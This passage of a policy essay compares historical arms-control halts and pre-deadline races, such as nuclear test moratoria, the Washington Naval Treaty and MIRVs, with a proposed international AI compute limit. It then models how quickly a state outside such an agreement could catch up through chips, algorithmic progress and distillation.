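### 1963–1980: a treaty with two nuclear powers outside it

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere again as long as other states also refrained. He had some political support for this. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, 34 senators had called in late May for a partial ban, and for the United States to stop testing in the atmosphere and under water even if Moscow refused one. The risk was also smaller than his words suggest, because the Soviet Union carried out 78 atmospheric tests in 1962 but none in 1963.

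Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections, so the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. Ten days later they had agreed a text banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It became known as the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty and entered into force on 10 October.

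The negotiators knew that France and China would probably stay out. Isolating China was one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a treaty. His advisers thought that international pressure might stop China's nuclear programme, and they considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if pressure failed. Khrushchev ignored the American hints. A senior CIA official had already warned that Moscow did not have the leverage to change China's mind. Kennedy also hinted to France that he could offer American help that would make its atmospheric tests unnecessary. President de Gaulle replied that France could not accept help that came with conditions on how it used its weapons.

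The Americans also wanted a way out if an outsider's tests became dangerous, partly because the Senate would not approve a treaty without one. One idea from February 1963 was to allow withdrawal only after two or three years, so that France could finish testing before China began. In Moscow the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, asked for a clause that named nuclear explosions as the ground for leaving. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected that this singled out possible violators. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records Harriman's answer that the explosion could come from "anyone outside the three". They agreed that a country could withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject put its supreme interests at risk. Gromyko made clear that everyone would understand this to mean explosions.

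China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect. It carried out 23 atmospheric tests up to 1980, and France carried out 46 between 1966 and 1974. Strictly, these tests broke Kennedy's condition that other states refrain from testing. None of the three original parties withdrew from the treaty or resumed atmospheric testing.

Even without France and China, the treaty removed most of the fallout. The two countries carried out 69 atmospheric tests over 17 years, while the United States and the Soviet Union carried out 117 in 1962 alone. The difference in energy released was even greater. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* gives 21.9 megatons for all of China's atmospheric tests and 10 for all of France's, against 247 for the Soviet Union's. The reduction in fallout benefited public health. A tentative American government study in 2001 estimated that fallout from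 the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

The treaty did little to slow weapons development. From 1964 until they stopped testing, the United States carried out 683 underground tests and the Soviet Union 494. American arms-control officials had predicted that a ban would push France and China towards an early halt, but neither country stopped testing early.

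The treaty was also stable largely because the superpowers could move their tests underground. A party worried about Chinese progress could respond with underground tests of its own without leaving the treaty. The United States also watched countries outside the treaty, and the Pentagon monitored French tests in the Pacific to learn about France's capabilities. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the State Department thought in 1972 that this monitoring might have violated the treaty.

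### 1985–1987: a halt nobody joined

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet tests and proposed that the United States do the same. The United States kept testing. Gorbachev extended the halt twice and said the Soviet Union would not test until after the next American explosion. That explosion took place in Nevada on 22 March 1986, but the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that Moscow would still hold off until at least the end of the month. After another American test in April, the Soviet government declared itself free to resume. *Soviets End Nuclear Testing Moratorium*, a news article from that month, reports that it accused the United States of putting military interests ahead of mankind's wish to end "nuclear madness".

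The Soviet Union carried out no nuclear tests in 1986, while the United States carried out 14, France 8 and Britain 1. The Soviet pause in testing lasted at least sixteen months. In 1987 the Soviet Union carried out 23 tests.

Those American tests can't have changed the military balance much, since the United States had already conducted more than 900 and the Soviet Union more than 600. Moscow's stated complaint was that nobody had reciprocated. But Washington, like the doubting state described earlier, does not seem to have preferred a mutual halt over continued testing by both sides, so the Soviet threat to resume gave it little reason to stop.

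### 1991–1996: waiting for China

The next halts began as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and declared a moratorium in 1991. The United States stopped after a test on 23 September 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Britain had to stop too, because all its tests since 1962 had been joint tests with the United States in Nevada. France conducted six tests in 1991 and none in 1992.

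China kept testing, with two tests in 1992, one in 1993 and two in 1994. The others did not resume testing in response, and negotiations for a complete ban began in 1994. France did test again in 1995 and 1996, shortly before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China conducted its last test, its ninth since the start of 1992, on 29 July 1996 and signed the treaty eight weeks later.

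China is the only outsider in these cases that tested through a halt and then stopped alongside the others. It could first complete the tests it wanted, so the others' patience was not the only reason it stopped. Their waiting did keep the negotiations going, and they gave up relatively little by it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the United States has run a scientific programme since 1993 to check, without test explosions, that its weapons work.

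The United States also kept its halt when weaker newcomers tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the five older nuclear powers responded with a known explosive test. The halt came under more pressure in October 2025, when President Trump ordered tests, claiming that other countries were testing. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions for the time being, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). In February 2026, Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) still described the danger of a return to explosive testing as higher than it had been in decades.

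An outsider's test can matter legally even when it makes no military difference. In December 2025 a defence bill before the US Senate contained a clause that would lift the American ban on nuclear testing once a foreign state tested. The Washington Times (2025) interpreted the wording to mean that North Korea's past tests would be enough to lift the ban.

### Why did some halts survive?

| Halt | Who stopped | Who continued | How long the restraint lasted |
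|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain | About six months |
| 1958–1961 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | France | Two years and ten months |
| From 1963, atmospheric tests only | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | France until 1974, China until 1980 | No return to atmospheric testing |
| 1985–1987 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | At least sixteen months |
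| From the early 1990s | Russia, United States, Britain; France with a break | China until 1996 | No known explosive test by Russia, the United States or Britain through 2025 |

Tests by France and China did not shift the balance enough to end the others' restraint in any of these cases. The halts of 1958, 1961 and 1987 ended because of rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, either of which could threaten the other's position. France and China were far behind. China conducted 45 tests in total, compared with more than a thousand by the United States.

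Factors other than the size of the gap could also explain these outcomes, and five cases are too few to separate them. The parties gave up less in the two halts that lasted. After 1963 they could still test underground, and after 1992 the United States and Russia had large, well-tested arsenals and were no longer Cold War enemies. The halt of 1958–1961 required two hostile powers to give up all testing while one of them believed it was losing, and neither trusted the other's word about underground tests.

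If the gap in capability between states matters most, an AI agreement could survive if a state years behind stayed out, but would be fragile if the United States or China did. The comparison is less encouraging if what matters most is how little states give up by holding back, because a strict compute limit would leave developers no equivalent of underground testing. The closest substitute would be improving their algorithms while staying below the limit, and the more capability they gained that way, the less the limit would restrain them.

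The nuclear outsiders were also far from building anything new. France and China were mostly learning to make weapons that the superpowers already had, and the superpowers' existing bombs continued to deter them throughout. An AI developer that caught up with parties that had paused could go on to build something they did not have. No nuclear outsider built a weapon the parties lacked during a halt, so we can't tell from these cases how long the parties would have kept waiting if one had.

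## When have states tested or built just before a limit took effect?

States that intend to accept a limit can also exploit the time before it takes effect. In 1958, the three nuclear powers crowded tests into the last weeks before their halt. The value of a late burst of activity depends on whether the agreement lets a state keep the results, and on what its rivals get in return.

### 1921–1922: the dispute over the Mutsu

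The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive naval race when they met France and Italy in Washington on 12 November 1921 to negotiate limits. On the first day the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping every capital ship (battleship or battlecruiser) still under construction and building no new ones for ten years. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, his plan left each of the three leading navies one recently completed ship: the British Hood, the American Maryland and the Japanese Nagato.

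Hughes also wanted Japan to scrap the Nagato's sister ship, the Mutsu. Japan replied that the Mutsu was already complete, since its navy had commissioned her nineteen days before the conference opened.

Japan had not started the Mutsu to beat a treaty, although the date looks convenient. Workers had laid the keel in June 1918. A parliamentary answer of February 1921 in Hansard (1921), the record of the British Parliament, gave the middle of that year as the probable completion date, so the ship was, if anything, late. It did help Japan that a navy decides for itself when to commission a ship.

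The talks were deadlocked by 30 November. In mid-December Hughes met privately with the Japanese navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, and the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour. Hughes said that if Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States and Britain would "have to build". He proposed that the United States finish two battleships. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable, and asked for two ships of the huge new G3 design. Hughes thought these would upset the balance between Britain and the United States, so Balfour settled for two smaller ships.

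The treaty text, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives the resulting fleets:

| Navy | Tons kept at first | Extra ships allowed | Older ships scrapped in return | Tons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | Two already under construction | Two | 525,850 |
| Britain | 580,450 | Two new ones of up to 35,000 tons | Four | 558,950 |
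| Japan | 301,320, including the Mutsu | None | None from this list | 301,320 |

Japan also gave up an obsolete battleship, the Settsu. Under Hughes's plan, each of the three navies would have had one of the newest ships. Under the treaty, the United States and Britain had three each and Japan had two. Japan's decision to keep one ship thus led to four more for the other two navies, and Japan lost its parity with them in the class that mattered most.

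Britain formally ordered four G3s a few weeks before the conference. Navy General Board says historians agree that these orders were purely bargaining chips, which the Treasury never intended to fund. The negotiators still counted all four ships in the tonnage that Britain was giving up.

The Americans, meanwhile, kept building. A Virginia shipyard launched the battleship West Virginia on 19 November, a week after Hughes offered to scrap every unfinished ship. The builders had spent $15 million on the ship and needed another $10 million to finish it, according to *The Naval Ratio* (1921), a report in New Zealand's Hokitika Guardian. Hughes had first planned to complete the Colorado and the Washington, but later chose the West Virginia over the Washington because more had been spent on it. If navies had known that rule in advance, they would have gained by spending quickly.

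But most late building was wasted. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), counted thirty American ships to be eliminated, fifteen of them unfinished. The United States had already spent $332 million on the unfinished ships. Britain was to lose twenty ships and Japan eighteen.

The treaty also gave navies no reason to rush construction after signing. It did not enter into force until August 1923, eighteen months after signature, but it named the capital ships each power could keep, and navies had to dispose of nearly all the others, "built or building". A navy could, however, convert two of the hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, submarines or aircraft. Salmond complained that it held back the battleship while leaving its most formidable enemy, the aeroplane, free to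 develop.

### 1968–1972: missiles with several warheads

A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. President Johnson approved an American MIRV programme in January 1965, partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defences. Two years later he proposed talks on limiting strategic weapons, and State Department experts suggested banning tests of new ones, which would have covered MIRVs. From then on American officials knew that a limit was possible.

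*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, signalled in June 1968 that he was ready for more concrete discussions, and that the United States carried out the first MIRV test on 16 August. According to Hill Air Force Base's *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch* (2018), the missile flew about five thousand miles from Florida to a target area near Ascension Island. Days later, the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia ended plans for talks that autumn.

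President Nixon took office in January 1969 but did not begin exploratory talks until November, and testing continued in the meantime. By June the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs, and it planned 21 more flights over the following year. Senator Edward Brooke had asked Nixon in April to propose an immediate moratorium on such tests, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, advised against it because it would "tie your hand". Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency and would lead the American negotiators, wanted both countries to stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Nixon rejected this too, and the first missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1970, while the talks were under way.

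Testing mattered more here than it had for the Mutsu, because it made a later ban much harder to check. Satellites and radar could observe a flight test, but once a country had finished testing and put the missiles in silos, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile held one warhead or several. The Soviet Union also refused inspections on its territory. Each American flight test left less time to limit MIRVs because, as Kieninger explains, the two sides had to agree before either had tested enough to have a working weapon.

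The American military argued that even a ban on flight tests would need inspectors. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) disputes that this was the real obstacle and concludes that the Nixon administration mainly wanted freedom of action. An official advisory committee had told the administration that it could monitor such a ban without inspections, and Nixon told his military chiefs in 1971, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves."

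The Soviet Union also built up its forces before agreeing to a limit. It had rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and its leaders wanted to catch up before negotiating. In late 1966 the Pentagon expected it to have at most about 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1968, compared with 1,054 American ones. The interim agreement that the two countries signed in May 1972 limited the Soviet Union to 1,607 launchers and the United States to the same 1,054. The freeze therefore let the Soviet Union keep what it had built while putting off a deal.

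The 1972 agreement, part of SALT I, limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. By the White House's count, the United States could have about 5,900 warheads on its permitted missiles, and the Soviet Union about 3,700 if it had no MIRVs. Kissinger told senators that the American lead would last for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union acquired MIRVs.

The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974, about four years after the United States, and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Soviet missiles were also larger and could carry more. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, describes the new generation as a real threat to the American Minuteman force. MIRVs also made a crisis more dangerous because a few accurate missiles could destroy many of the other side's in their silos, which gave both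 sides a reason to strike first.

Smith had warned in 1969 that if negotiators leave a weapon out of an agreement, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Soviet Union might have developed MIRVs whatever the Americans did, but the United States gave up its best chance to find out and lost its advantage within a few years.

### 1967: a cut-off date in the past

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after that cutoff, so a government that read the final text could not gain the status by rushing to test a device.

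The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested before the cut-off. China first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before it. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992, but the definition had always covered them, so they could join without giving up their weapons. The five agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Every other party had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of its civilian nuclear material.

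India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. India objected that the treaty divided countries permanently into two classes, and in May 1974 it tested a device in what it called a peaceful explosion. Pakistan began its weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and it tested in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but many historians believe that it assembled its first devices around the time of the war of June 1967, months after the cut-off date.

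Because of the fixed date, any of the three would have to disarm before it could join now. South Africa did this, dismantling a small secret arsenal before joining in 1991.

The cut-off date did not stop most countries from joining. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed AI treaty published alongside the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down. The date can't be the only reason, because the treaty also offered help with civilian nuclear power, and many of its members relied on American or Soviet protection.

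The proposed AI treaty would cap ordinary training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of models that existed before it took effect at 10²³ FLOP. A developer that had rushed to finish a large model could then do little to improve it by training. But it could still complete the original run the day before the treaty took effect. Setting the cutoff at a date already past would prevent this.

### 1974–1976: twenty-one months to finish large tests

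Some agreements deliberately delay their limits. On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Under the treaty, the limit would apply only from 31 March 1976.

Both countries used the interval to set off explosions that the treaty would soon forbid. In the first three months of 1976, the United States tested several devices of more than 200 kilotons in Nevada, the last about two weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out large tests on Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. After the deadline, both said they would respect the limit. But the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure each other's explosions.

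The limit let both countries keep the larger warheads they had already tested but stopped them from testing new ones at full power. Both had the same notice and had large designs to try, so the delay probably did not favour either of them much. A country still learning to make large warheads would have lost more under the same limit, but no such country was party to the treaty.

### 1995–1998: the last tests before a complete ban

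Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in Geneva in January 1994, so every government with a testing programme could expect the limit. France had not tested since 1991. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of up to eight tests in the Pacific. His government said it needed them to check a new warhead and to gather data for computer simulations that would replace testing.

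France carried out six nuclear tests between September 1995 and January 1996, despite protests across the Pacific and a boycott of French goods. In August 1995, it had backed a ban with no exemption for small tests. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when it opened for signature on 24 September 1996, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled its test site.

China conducted two nuclear tests in 1995 and two more in 1996, then declared a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Outside analysts thought the tests were meant to produce smaller, lighter warheads for a new generation of missiles. China, unlike France, has not ratified the treaty.

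India had asked for a test ban as early as 1954, but it refused this one. Its diplomats argued that the established nuclear powers had finished the tests they needed and could keep improving their weapons in laboratories, without any timetable for giving them up. They also objected to the rule for entry into force, which requires ratification by 44 states that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. India was one of the 44, so the text made the treaty depend on India's ratification after India had said it would not sign.

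In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. The treaty's supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it that September. In May 1998 India announced five nuclear explosions on two days, and Pakistan responded within weeks with what it said were six. Both countries then declared moratoriums on testing, but neither has signed the treaty.

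The 44-state rule ensures that the ban can't take effect without every important nuclear state, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. In 2026 nine ratifications were still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified. Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023 while remaining a signatory, saying this put it in the same position as the United States.

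The tests of 1995 and 1996 were the last before a limit that has never formally bound any state. The pause that followed depends on national policy, and mixed American statements since October 2025 leave it unclear how the United States would respond if it concluded that another country had tested.

### Did the late gains buy agreement or make it unequal?

A last round of tests or building may make a state willing to accept a ban, because it gives the state what it needs to live with one. France is the best example. It tested, stopped short of the number it had announced, and then closed its site, which it would hardly have done if it had only been stalling. Its generals and weapons scientists could support a ban more easily once they had data for the simulations. But a government that wants more tests has an incentive to call them essential, and nobody can show that France would have refused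 to sign without them.

It is equally hard to know whether Japan would have walked out over the Mutsu. Navy General Board says that keeping the ship was non-negotiable for Japan, but a Press Association cable from the time, *The Naval Ratio*, reported that Japan had already accepted its place in the ratio unconditionally and that Kato had added an "earnest plea" for the ship. If the cable was right, Hughes may have conceded more than he had to.

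India saw the same history as favouring states that had tested early. The nuclear powers had used testing to build reliable arsenals and then proposed to forbid it, so a ban would constrain them less than a country that had tested only once. That description is hard to dispute, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the inequality explicit. But a ban was not necessarily bad for every state that had not tested. Most of them had no wish to test, and they gained if their neighbours didn't test either.

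Both readings can be true of the same test. It is more useful for the other governments to ask what happens to the inequality afterwards. At Washington the rivals were allowed ships of their own, and all five powers signed. In 1972 the Soviet Union was free to build the same kind of missile, and soon did. In 1996 India was offered neither compensation nor a chance to catch up, and it stayed out of the treaty and later tested.

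A gain made just before a limit takes effect is also worth more the longer others take to match it. The Soviet Union needed about four years to match American MIRVs, and it could work on them openly because SALT I did not forbid them. If an agreement forbids others from catching up, a lead won in the final weeks can last as long as the agreement, unless an outsider closes the gap.

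## How fast could a state outside the agreement catch up?

An outsider needs chips, a building with enough electricity to run them, researchers and good training methods. It needs less of each if it can get a model that someone else has already trained. The United States is ahead on all of these, but its lead is much larger in chips than in models.

### What an outsider would start with

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its running data collection *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. About 18% is left for everyone else. The gap between the United States and China looks wider by ownership. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71% and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

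The 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a leading chip that first shipped in 2022) into China by the end of 2025, though it could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents.

China can't easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei has been using a stockpile of foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

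Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts to power them, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Still, if each H100-equivalent sustained the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed earlier, Horinger could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days. Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, but even at a third of that speed the run would take less than two weeks.

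A state that has chips but no data centre to house them might be able to build one in a year or less. Finke cites construction times of around four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and twelve months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

American companies also have an advantage in hiring. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho adds that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with most of the drop in the last year, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026).

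The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so the gap between Chinese and American models is probably now near the bottom of its earlier range.

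Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", but Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thinks it may be widening. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese models held the top five places by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. But most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, so heavy use doesn't settle whether the gap is closing.

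### A formula for catching up

Suppose the parties stop where they are, and the outsider can afford a fraction f of the computation in their largest training runs. Each year the outsider's computation grows by a factor g, and better methods let it get the same result with a times less computation. Relative to the parties, its largest run after t years is worth f × (g × a)^t. It draws level when this reaches 1, which gives

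t = ln(1/f) / ln(g × a)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

An outsider with a twentieth of the frontier's computation (f = 1/20) catches up in about 1.7 years if it doubles its computation (g = 2) and improves its methods threefold (a = 3) every year. If the parties deny it new chips (g = 1), it needs about 2.7 years. But if its methods improve sixteenfold every year (a = 16), it needs about 1.1 years even without new chips.

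Catch-up time depends on the logarithm of the outsider's initial computation, so a head start in chips helps less than it appears to. With no new chips and a = 3, halving that computation delays the outsider by less than eight months.

The formula also assumes that the parties' methods don't improve, which a compute limit alone wouldn't ensure. If their methods improve by a factor b each year, the outsider's relative gain is only g × a / b. An outsider whose methods improve as fast as the parties' can gain on them only through chips. Starting from a twentieth of the parties' level, it would need 4.3 years to catch up if its computation doubled annually, and it would never catch up without new chips.

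China's record provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its "speculative guesstimate" for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed, is ten times as much. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation reaches the leader's present level in seven months, g × a must be about 50. If it takes four months, g × a must be 1,000. Chips and home-grown methods seem unlikely to improve that quickly, so either followers get a lot of help from the leaders or the benchmarks overstate how capable the followers' models are.

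### How fast do methods improve?

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho collects estimates of a that range from about 1.1 to 300 per year. His own guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, though he says his guess might change for trivial reasons.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a method. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay the same. Ho suspects that most of the progress others measure comes from better data, which Gundlach's figure excludes. An influential 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found an improvement of about 3 times a year between 2012 and 2023, but it covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. Much recent progress has come from the training after that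 phase, when developers train models to reason through problems.

The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly the computation needed for a given result falls after someone first achieves it. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* groups models from 2023 to 2025 by benchmark score and tracks the smallest training run that reached each score. The computation needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 using a weighted average. The paper's overall estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is a factor of 20 a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

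Those results rest on few models. The measured rate is about 2 a year for one score and almost 30,000 for another. A reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. The author removed both, which left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and the reader withdrew that claim. A harder problem to fix is that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, so some of the measured progress may only be improvement at taking tests.

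Algorithmic progress may also depend on how much computation a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, all the improvements studied raise efficiency more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. Most of this gain comes from two changes that help large runs more than small ones, so a state with few chips would get less from the same ideas. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of that estimate.

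The choice of a matters more than almost anything else in the formula:

| Estimate | Yearly improvement (a) | Time to close a twentyfold gap without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6 | 6.4 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 | 2.7 years |
| Ho's best guess, all training | 10 | 1.3 years |
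| Catch-up rate, median | 16 | 1.1 years |
| Catch-up rate, weighted average | 60 | 9 months |

The catch-up rates are the closest match to an outsider's situation, since an outsider would be repeating results that others had already achieved. But they describe a whole industry, in which any developer could set the next record for the smallest training run, often with help from a stronger model released in the meantime. An outsider working alone while everyone else paused would probably improve more slowly.

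### What the formula leaves out

A state can skip much of the work if a developer has released the weights of a good model, which are the numbers that training produces. The state then needs only enough chips to run the model. Given the 2026 gap between open and closed models, it would start about four months behind the best closed models, and it would have to do its own training to get further. Stealing the weights of one of the best closed models would eliminate that gap.

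A developer without access to a stronger model's weights can still train its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho thinks distillation can probably reduce the computation needed several-fold, but doubts that it can close a tenfold gap. In the formula, a fivefold saving raises f from 1/20 to 1/4. With no new chips and a = 3, the time to catch up falls from 2.7 years to 1.3.

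Distillation has limits, however. Models much smaller than the original lose a lot of its ability, and a company can keep its best model from the public. Copying also mainly helps a developer catch up rather than overtake. Nor does it seem to explain all of the progress Chinese developers have made. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain.

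Developers can learn each other's methods without copying a model's answers. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier developer jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes again. Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. A training limit would leave some of the best researchers with less to do at home, and a state outside the agreement could offer them the work that the limit forbids.

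If the leaders stopped, followers would soon run out of published methods and existing models to copy, and would then have to make discoveries themselves. That takes chips as well as talent. AI companies spend most of their computation on experiments, and Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and test. So a and g aren't really independent. A state denied chips would have a lower a as well, so assuming g = 1 and a = 16 is too pessimistic about how long the parties could wait.

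AI systems that do AI research could raise *a* again. Ho describes their effect in April 2026 as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expects that to change within a few years. The benefit would go mostly to whoever could run the most copies of the best models. Even then, the gains may be limited. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining it could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

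### China, the United States or a smaller state

If China stayed outside an American-led limit, it might start with about a tenth of the frontier's computation, as in the comparison of R1 with o1. Huawei's 2026 output would add about 44% to China's stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents, so g is about 1.4 without imports. China would then catch up in 1.6 years if a is 3, and in about nine months if a is 16. From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average and fourteen at most, which fits the faster estimate better. A coalition that needed a year to notice, agree and restart its own training would probably be too late.

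Chip sales would let an outside state catch up sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States exports three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so China's stock would nearly triple in a year, and with a = 3 it would catch up in about 1.1 years instead of 1.6.

China could also raise f by reassigning chips it already has from other work. At the speed assumed earlier, Horinger alone could repeat a run of o1's estimated size in about two weeks. A government that pooled several such sites for one project might start much closer to the frontier than its companies do now.

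If the United States stayed outside the agreement, it would already be ahead, with the best models and most of the chips, and the parties' restraint would only widen its lead. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With a = 3, each year's largest run is worth fifteen of the previous year's. If China were seven months behind and stopped for a year while the United States kept up its pace, China would end the year nineteen months behind.

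The parties could still slow American growth if they included the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Stopping deliveries would bring g down towards 1, but it would not affect the chips already installed, and American researchers would keep improving their methods.

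A smaller state outside a joint American-Chinese limit might have a hundredth of the frontier's computation. With no new chips, it would need 4.2 years to catch up if a, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, were 3, or 1.7 years if a were 16. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's expectation of "many years" fits only the slower rate.

China makes its own chips and invents methods that others adopt, so it can keep growing whatever the coalition does. The smaller state depends on the parties for nearly everything in the formula, and this sets it apart from China more than the size of the gap does. If the United States, China and their close allies refused to supply it, it could hardly replace the chips that wore out, and no frontier developer would still be working in the open for it to learn from. If it lost a fifth of its computing power each year (g = 0.8) while its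 methods improved at Gundlach's rate of 1.6, it would need almost nineteen years to catch up. If it lost two fifths a year, g × a would be 0.96, and it would fall further behind for as long as those losses continued.

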